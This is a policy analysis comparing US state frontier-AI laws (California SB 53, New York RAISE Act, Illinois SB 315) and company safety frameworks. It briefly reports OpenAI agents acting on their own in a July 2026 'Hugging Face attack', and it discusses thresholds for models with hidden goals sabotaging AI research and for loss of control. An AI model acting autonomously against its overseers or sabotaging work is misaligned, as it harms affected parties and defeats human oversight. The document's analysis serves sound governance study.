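Neither Xinhua nor Boone mentions a claim under SB 53. Bonta relied on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Fines for unfair competition are much smaller than those under SB 53, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, although they can add up. But Bonta could ask the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a penalty.

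The older laws also let the attorney general argue that the testing itself was unsafe. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes him as saying at a press conference, "Don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards." SB 53 contains no such general rule, though SB 1047 would have come close to one. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

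#### Proposals for a stronger law

*Trust but Verify*, published six days before the lawsuit, calls SB 53 a "critical first step". It says California should build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It treats some basic matters as still open, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The paper's list of gaps is more persuasive than its praise because its authors are sympathetic to the law. Cuéllar co-led the working group that proposed the approach, and another contributor now works for the Office of Emergency Services.

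Newsom went further than the Carnegie report. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) summarises two auditing laws he had signed in September. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved organisations that verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. He also ordered state agencies to study compulsory verification and emergency shutdown.

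The Governor of California published the resulting recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under these recommendations, the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards. Independent testing would be compulsory during training, development and deployment, and companies would report more kinds of incident. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

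Much of this resembles SB 1047, including the state standards, outside checks and ability to shut a model down. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted the original bill. Newsom can fairly reply that he asked for evidence in 2024 and got it from the incidents of 2026. But OpenAI announced the best-known of those incidents, the Hugging Face attack, on its own, and the state did not consider it reportable under SB 53.

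The recommendations are not yet law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the decision will fall mainly to the legislature and his successor.

### The yearly review of the definitions

SB 53 also requires the California Department of Technology to advise the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, on whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The stated aim is for "frontier model" to apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The legislature thus used 10^26 operations as a temporary stand-in for the relative idea of the frontier in the Bletchley and Seoul texts.

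The department must consult academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies, and consider thresholds used elsewhere. If a federal law or regulation defines the same category, the department must align with that definition as far as is consistent with SB 53's purposes. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

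No single measure meets all three criteria, since outsiders usually cannot verify compute and nobody can test a model's abilities before it is trained. The department could recommend combining measures, such as a lower compute threshold with a capability test. The committee's September analysis explicitly allows criteria based on capability.

The department's recommendations don't change the definitions unless the legislature passes a bill. SB 1047 would have let the Board of Frontier Models change the bill's scope by regulation, and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power over who counted as a large developer. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, unless two thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. A definition recommended at the start of 2027 would therefore not normally apply until January 2028.

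## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. The bill defined frontier models in its own way and banned the release of dangerous ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators replace most of the text with California's. Illinois adopted the same definition in 2026 and also required a yearly independent audit. The three states now share a definition of a frontier model but place different requirements on developers. As of early December 2026, only California's law had taken effect.

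### The version passed in June 2025

The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that both houses passed, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered any model made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Distillation means using a large model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

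Cost covered only the final training run, priced at average published US cloud rates when training began. A company with its own chips could not use a lower internal price, and failed experiments did not count.

Under the June text, if a company spent $200 million training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and then $8 million distilling it into a smaller one, both would be frontier models. At the same price per operation, the distillation would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold.

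The clause had a narrow effect because the Act's duties applied only to "large developers", which had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have made a frontier model but owed no duties for it. The Act covered smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build only if they were distilled from a frontier model and belonged to a large developer. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, describes the Act as covering these models but leaves out both conditions. The clause would also have been hard to apply, because many developers train models partly on text generated by other models, and someone would have had to decide when the result had "similar or equivalent capabilities".

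The Act's strongest provision banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. If a person misused a model, the developer was responsible only if the developer had contributed substantially to the harm, could have foreseen the misuse and could reasonably have prevented it.

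Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum listed the ban under "strict liability" in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. That label is misleading. Strict liability does not depend on how careful someone was, but a court applying the ban would have had to decide which risks were reasonable.

"Deploy" included using a model as well as releasing it, with exceptions for developing that same model and for evaluating models. On a literal reading, using one model to help build its successor counted as deploying the first one, so the ban applied. SB 1047 had contained a similar ban on releases.

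### The governor's amendments

New York governors often sign a bill after legislative leaders promise to pass a second one that changes it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Hochul threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's law. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the sponsor, negotiated a compromise that used much of California's text but kept several of the RAISE Act's provisions. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025.

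Legislators introduced the changes in January as A 9449 and an identical Senate bill, S 8828. The Senate passed its bill 58 to 1, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The original act was due to take effect ninety days after it became law, which by a literal count was 19 March. The version with the ban therefore seems to have been in force for about a week before the amendments moved the effective date to 1 January 2027.

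The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals and replaces the original provisions.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Any AI model above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or a model distilled from one for over $5 million | Foundation model above 10^26 operations, counting the developer's later modifications |
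| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million training frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Harm to people | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Release that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Not required |
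| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The new text drops the distillation clause and the ban. The $8 million model in the example would probably not be a frontier model under it, because training that model takes too few operations. A lawyer might argue that the large model's training counts too, since the total includes modifications to "a preceding foundation model", but training a new model on an old one's outputs doesn't obviously modify the old one.

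In other ways the new definition is wider. It covers a model trained with more than 10^26 operations even if the training cost only $60 million. Smaller frontier developers, which had no duties under the June 2025 text, now have some. But some companies with expensive models lost most of their duties. The June text would have treated a laboratory that had spent $300 million on training and sold almost nothing as a large developer. Under the amended Act, as under SB 53, that laboratory does not need a safety framework and faces no fine under the main penalty provision.

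Nothing directly replaced the ban. A company may promise in its own framework not to release a model above a certain level of risk, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks that promise. Without such a promise, the Act does not stop the release.

Legislators also narrowed what developers must report. The June text required them to report a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI's agents did something very like this in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. The amended Act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the attack was presumably not reportable in New York, just as it was not in California.

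### What still differs from California

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so it cannot wait to finish an internal investigation before reporting. Repeat violations can cost $3 million, three times California's maximum. Injunctions appear only in the June 2025 text, although Gluck lists them among the amended Act's remedies.

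A new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will administer the Act. Large frontier developers must file a statement with the office naming their main owners and contacts, renew it every two years, and share the cost of running the office. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for these companies. The office must also publish the names of developers that have filed, giving New York an official public list of large frontier developers, which California lacks.

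The office can also write regulations. It may consider new reporting or publication requirements, such as plans for sharing information after an incident. This power could become the most important difference from California's law, because California's agencies can only recommend such changes to the legislature. But the office can only write regulations to implement the Act, so it probably can't change the 10^26 threshold.

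Unlike California's law, New York's Act has no whistleblower protections. It also exempts universities doing academic research and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. That geographic limit is unlikely to exclude a chatbot available nationwide.

### Illinois SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. (Most accounts give this date, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July.) The House had passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Frontier AI Audits* (2026).

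The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines foundation model, frontier model, large frontier developer and catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California's law. Its 72-hour deadline, penalties and registration of large developers resemble New York's, and its whistleblower provisions resemble California's.

#### The audit

The main addition is a third-party audit of whether a large frontier developer has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency. Developers must hire an auditor each year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor needs access to staff or contractors with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It may see unredacted documents, but the company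 can require it to read them on the company's premises and forbid copying.

The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can also ask for the report, but the company may redact their copy on the same grounds.

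The Act requires audits of a company's compliance, although the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes them as "independent inspections of AI systems". An auditor could find full compliance with a framework that tolerates too much risk. But an audit could settle disputes like the one over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, because the auditor could ask to see them. The published findings would also help California's attorney general, because large developers will probably use one framework for all three states.

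#### Supporters and opponents

Pritzker argued that states had to act because the federal government was "unwilling to step in", MeriTalk reports. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. Trade groups criticised it over liability, auditing standards and the effect on open-source work. Their worry about standards seems reasonable. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the well-established standards of that kind are for financial accounts, not AI safety frameworks.

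Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the House, had earlier proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which combined rules for frontier developers, including audits, with child-protection rules for chatbot companies. SB 315 dropped the child-protection rules. A rival Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected a frontier developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. SB 315 contains no such protection and leaves duties under other laws in place.

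The Act also stops cities and counties from regulating "artificial intelligence frontier models". The clause covers only those models, so it leaves open whether Chicago, for example, could pass rules on hiring software. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the clause more broadly, as reserving AI regulation to the state.

### The three laws side by side

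| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
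| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly independent audit | None | None | Required |
| New whistleblower protections | Yes | None | Yes |

Lawyers describe the result in opposite ways. Davis Wright Tremaine calls it a de facto national compliance standard, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls it "essentially a national framework". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see "an emerging patchwork". The first description is more accurate for frontier models, because a developer can determine once whether the laws apply to it and then meet the strictest version of each duty by reporting within 72 hours and commissioning one audit a year. Three separate agencies may still interpret the same words differently, though.

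### Why the states chose one definition

The states might not have agreed. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared bills in California, New York and Michigan and found that the debate over AI governance was still unsettled. State Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced the Michigan bill, HB 4668. According to the Reason Foundation, the bill had no compute threshold and covered any entity that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model.

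A spending test would cover a large developer's cheaper models however the company made them, so nobody would need to prove distillation. But it could miss a company that found a much cheaper way to train dangerous models. Michigan had not enacted the bill by August 2026, when only three states had such laws. Even so, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts Michigan's bill and one in Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. The states agreed less on which developers should have to publish them.

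Governors contributed much to the convergence. Newsom had vetoed the stronger SB 1047, and Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes a wider pattern in which state legislators returned with narrower bills after governors had vetoed or derailed broader ones. SB 53 was the obvious text to copy because Newsom had already signed it in California, where many of the companies are based.

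Illinois legislators also wanted uniformity. They modelled their bill on California's and New York's laws, hoping to further a national standard that they thought the federal government had failed to provide, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The companies had reason to accept this. Once SB 53 applied to them, another law with the same definition added little to their obligations, while a law with a new one could have covered more of their models. Trump's campaign against state AI laws probably also made a common text more attractive, because it relied partly on complaints about a patchwork.

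### The price of uniformity

A shared definition spares developers compliance work that does nothing for safety. The Reason Foundation warned that if five or ten more states wrote their own definitions, developers would have to follow "a dozen different playbooks". Londono (2026) makes a similar complaint about the cost and confusion of a patchwork in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, another libertarian think tank. Londono, however, wants a federal law to end the patchwork. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, defends the approach they share and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

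The argument against copying California's law is that its legislature had already weakened the text to satisfy opponents. New York gave up its ban and its coverage of distilled models, and cut its maximum penalties by 90%. All three laws now share a narrow definition of a reportable incident, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not have to be reported under any of them. If each state had kept its own wording, one of the laws might have covered it. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* mocked legislators for worrying that a "semi-sentient" model would evade its developer's control, but after July 2026 it seems more likely that they covered that danger too narrowly.

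The definition and the ban followed California's, but other provisions became stricter. New York shortened the reporting deadline and raised the penalty for repeat offences, and Illinois kept both changes and added the audit that California had dropped. Without the compromise, New York might have had no law at all. The loss of the distillation clause is harder to defend. Developers know which of their small models they distilled from large ones, and the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that such models inherit much of the original's behaviour at a fraction of the cost.

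Some critics object that a few states are making rules for the whole country. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Reason magazine that state experiments should stay contained: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." The complaint is fair when rules force thousands of businesses in other states to redesign their products, but it is weaker here because these laws cover a handful of very large companies, many of them in California anyway.

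The three states may not keep the same definition. California's technology department must recommend any changes by January 2027, New York's office makes its first recommendations a year later, and the Illinois agency a year after that. Each legislature then decides whether to adopt them. If California lowers its threshold or adds a test of capability, a model could count as a frontier model there but not in New York or Illinois until those states make the same change.

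## How AI companies use the term in their own safety frameworks

California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but most of the big American developers already had one, often under another name. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each had two frameworks, a voluntary one and one written to comply with the law. Only the latter has "frontier" in its title. Meta removed the word from its framework's title in April 2026. The voluntary policies call for extra precautions based on a model's dangerous abilities, while the state laws use the amount of compute that went into training it.

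### Titles and definitions

The last four rows of this table come from the December 2025 edition of METR's survey of company policies, and those companies may have revised their documents since.

| Company | Title | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Four thresholds, such as significant help with biological weapons |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | Tiers of capability in cyberattack, weapons, sabotage and loss of control |
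| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | "High" or "Critical" capability |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Three risk tiers each for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | "Tracked" and "Critical" Capability Levels |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 (April 2026) | High or critical risk that a model contributes to a catastrophe |
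| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Capability ratings from low to critical |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Critical Capability Thresholds |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Numerical thresholds for malicious use and loss of control |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Risk categories that depend on capability, use and autonomy |

METR's survey covers twelve companies. Seven of them, including G42 and Cohere, had "frontier" in the title of their safety framework at the time. The other five included Magic, which had an AGI Readiness Policy, and Naver, which had an AI Safety Framework.

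Meta was one of the seven. The scope section of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* mentions the old title, Frontier AI Framework, but gives no reason for the change. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), describes the new version as "significantly updated and more rigorous". The framework still uses "Frontier AI" throughout. Its scope section refers to the term without defining it, whereas version 1.1 used the Seoul wording and covered Meta's forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

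Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general model with "high-impact capabilities" that come near or exceed "those of other Google models". Unlike the Seoul definition, this compares a model with Google's own products rather than with the best models in the world. Google's strongest model would therefore count even if it had fallen well behind its rivals, which is the cautious choice. But a model well below Google's best could fall outside the definition while outperforming most of what other companies sell. OpenAI made a similar argument about GPT-4.1 in 2025. Google DeepMind may still check models "not on the frontier" for large gains in ability.

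OpenAI uses "frontier" in two senses. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the word describes capabilities, and the company tracks "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm". In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the word describes models, and the definition comes from law. That document covers frontier models as SB 53 defines them, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models with systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI notes there that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on "specific legal compute thresholds".

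Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) hardly needs a definition of a frontier model, because it requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models, plus any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, "such as existential threats", and a footnote explains that Anthropic deals with the definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. A cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage could therefore count as a catastrophe under SB 53 but fall far short of one under Anthropic's policy.

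### From a dangerous ability to a release decision

The frameworks differ in detail but follow much the same sequence. Google DeepMind's version is among the most explicit:

1. **Name the danger.** Staff start from a severe harm, such as a biological attack, and work out the main ways a model could help bring it about.
2. **Set a threshold.** A Critical Capability Level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to play that part. The company also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below it, so that a model does not pass the real threshold between two rounds of testing.
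3. **Test.** Before a new model's first release outside Google, staff run "early warning evaluations". They give the model tools and extra computing power, because people who want to misuse it would do the same.
4. **Apply safeguards.** Some protect the model's weights from theft. Others limit what users can do with the model, for instance by training it to refuse, monitoring its use and closing accounts.
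5. **Decide.** Staff estimate the remaining risk and, for a model at a Critical Capability Level, write a "safety case", an argument that the risk is acceptably low. An internal body then approves the release or refuses it.

In 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower set of thresholds, the Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be "significant but not severe". A model that reaches one of these levels goes through a similar process but does not need a safety case.

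Testing gives less certainty than the sequence suggests. A test can miss an ability that a determined user would find, so OpenAI treats a single round of results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Tests can also overstate a model's usefulness, since a model that does well on a test of biological knowledge may still be of little use to someone in a laboratory. OpenAI therefore makes the final decision by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, and at Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessment. The frameworks give outsiders little basis for challenging any of these decisions.

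Companies also describe similar dangers with different thresholds. These are four of their thresholds for helping people without expert skills obtain weapons:

| Company | Who gets help | With what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated in the threshold |
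| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | The tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Attacks that cause severe harm, including nuclear and radiological ones | A world without generative AI |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Known biological or chemical weapons of medium impact | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |

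The last column matters because if a company compared each new model with last year's models, every release would add only a little help, and none might ever cross the threshold. A fixed starting point such as 2021 prevents this. Google DeepMind partly undoes this benefit later, because it may consider what rivals' current models can already do when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient.

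#### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, for example, Anthropic applied this sequence to Claude Opus 4.6, a model close to a threshold. The danger was that AI systems might take over AI research and that a model with hidden goals could sabotage the work. The threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, the policy then in force required Anthropic to identify in writing the most pressing risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

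Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but warned in the system card, the document that reports a model's test results, that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company had foreseen this problem when it launched Opus 4.5, and had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, in effect doing much of what the policy required for a model above the threshold.

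That was a sensible response to ambiguous evidence, but the policy did not require it. A company under more commercial pressure could have reached the same finding and done nothing further.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the entry-level threshold, which had become difficult to apply. Under version 3.4, a model reaches the threshold for automated research if either it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, computing and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, a combined gain of ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two years' gains into one, for a gain of 81-fold. This is a far higher bar than doing a junior researcher's job. A new threshold for misaligned AI in "high-stakes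 settings" covers the worry about sabotage.

In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the test again. The company would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI contributed more to progress but other sources contributed less, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It reasons that the trend might then continue. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Capability in the company, compute in the law

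The amount of compute used to train Opus 4.6 was not a factor in that decision, though it would be the first thing to establish under SB 53.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and finds that it can help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would require the company to reduce the risk sufficiently before releasing such a model, but the model would not count as a frontier model under SB 53. Suppose another model took 3 × 10^26 operations but was mediocre at biology, hacking and research. A large developer would have to publish a transparency report on it under SB 53, while the Preparedness Framework would require no special safeguards.

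A company can use capability as its trigger because it has the model, can test it repeatedly and does not need to convince a court that it set the threshold correctly. A legislature needs a rule that companies can apply in advance, so the state laws use compute to decide which models they cover and let developers set the capability thresholds.

The European Union's code of practice is stricter about those thresholds than SB 53. According to the passages METR quotes, SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, while companies that sign the European code must make theirs measurable. Signatories must also have at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, so that they don't run out of thresholds as their models improve. Some existing thresholds would be hard to measure. For example, Google DeepMind's critical level for cyberattacks is "sufficient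 uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", which two competent testers could easily interpret differently.

### METR's comparison of twelve policies

In its survey, METR checks each policy for nine elements and quotes the relevant passages. The December 2025 edition includes Anthropic's version 2.2, Google DeepMind's version 3.0 and Meta's framework under its old title. All three have since changed.

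| Element | Policies that have it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full ability | 7 |

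The three elements that every company has are mostly procedures. Fewer companies have elements that could delay a product or reveal that a model is more dangerous than it looked, such as conditions for stopping and thorough testing. Only six policies had conditions for halting both development and deployment, the strongest commitment in the Seoul text. That number was the same in METR's March edition, despite nine months of revisions since then.

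The policies are more alike in the dangers they cover. Every policy except Cohere's addresses biological or chemical weapons in some form, and most address cyberattacks. Six cover AI that automates AI research. Cohere and Nvidia pay more attention to risks in particular uses, and Cohere's list includes child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. These are serious harms, but the 2023 white paper did not base its definition of frontier AI on them, and a model far from the frontier could cause them.

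METR's table records whether a policy includes an element but not how good that element is, so it is more useful for showing what companies have agreed to discuss than how safe they are. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the same companies' frameworks are better evidence of quality.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, made the plainest promise to pause development and deployment. The company would do so if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

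The company had relaxed smaller rules before that. In 2024 it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level of danger before building models at the level below. That May it decided that its security standard for the current level did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders. The Obsolete article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published when Claude 4 Opus launched that month, argued that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

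Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a much larger change. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a model in two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
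- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

"Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automated AI research, so neither promise applies to a model that can help with weapons but cannot yet do the work of Anthropic's research staff. The list also leaves out perhaps the most worrying case, in which several companies have highly capable models and some have weak safeguards. For that case, Anthropic offers only a general assurance that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where its commitments do not apply.

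Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on the combined actions of all developers. It says that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen".

This argument has some merit, because a unilateral pause might achieve little, and a promise that a company would break under pressure is worth less than an honest plan. But the original pledge mattered mainly when stopping would hurt the company, most obviously by letting rivals get ahead. If every leading developer reasons this way, each can cite the others as a reason to continue, and none has a duty to stop. Anthropic seems to accept this implication, since it writes that the best way to implement its recommendations is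 probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

The new policy does add some checks. When Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the danger from other developers' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve the Risk Report. The report must also acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even if rivals' models pose them too. The policy requires a full outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and the report's public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The trust can also request an outside review of all or part of any report, though Anthropic may keep that review private.

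OpenAI had already made its policy depend partly on what its rivals release. Before April 2025, it said it would not release a model above "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). Its revised framework allowed it to release "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, and OpenAI said it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if another laboratory had already released a similar one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published at the time, described the new structure as more sensible and praised its attention to misaligned models inside the company. It also said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

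Google DeepMind's framework contains a milder version of the same idea. It describes the extra risk from releasing a Google model as "likely low" if similar models from other companies are already public and have few safeguards. This is often true of a single release, but repeated across the industry it could lower standards step by step, because each company that releases a model with weak safeguards gives the next one a reason to do the same. The framework also recommends very strong security for a model that could fully automate a team of AI researchers, but states that the whole field must adopt this level of protection.

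Meta's change is harder to classify. Its old framework had three outcomes, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists as "release", "do not release" and "stop development". The new version has "Deploy", "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations". The change is smaller than these labels suggest, because the old framework required Meta to stop development only if it could not reduce a critical risk, and the new one allows development to continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Meta also widened the critical level, which used to require that a model "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and now includes models that could "substantially contribute" to one during their development. Of the four companies that the Future of Life Institute accused of weakening or dropping their pause pledges, Meta seems to have the best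 defence.

### Documents written for the law

While the voluntary promises became more conditional, companies began writing frameworks for particular laws. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. In the announcement, Anthropic said the framework would cover SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond the law or differ from it.

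OpenAI made the same division five months later. Its Frontier Governance Framework is both its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of a framework it prepared under the European code. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

The two OpenAI documents overlap heavily. For biological and chemical weapons, tiers 2 and 3 of the new framework repeat the old one's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. For biology, this weakens the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's unpublished risk tiers, because a reader who knew that a model had reached High could work out that it belonged in at least tier 2. The complaint is stronger for loss of control, because OpenAI calls most of those tiers "exploratory", and the Midas Project argues that the older framework doesn't assess that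 risk at all.

The law also seems to have led OpenAI to address manipulation in its framework again. The April 2025 revision left manipulation out of its three tracked categories, and OpenAI told Fortune it would instead handle the risk through monitoring and its terms of service, including restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying. The 2026 document lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, so the European code is the more likely reason for the change. OpenAI still thinks that monitoring after release is usually better than testing beforehand, and it has yet to define any tiers for this risk.

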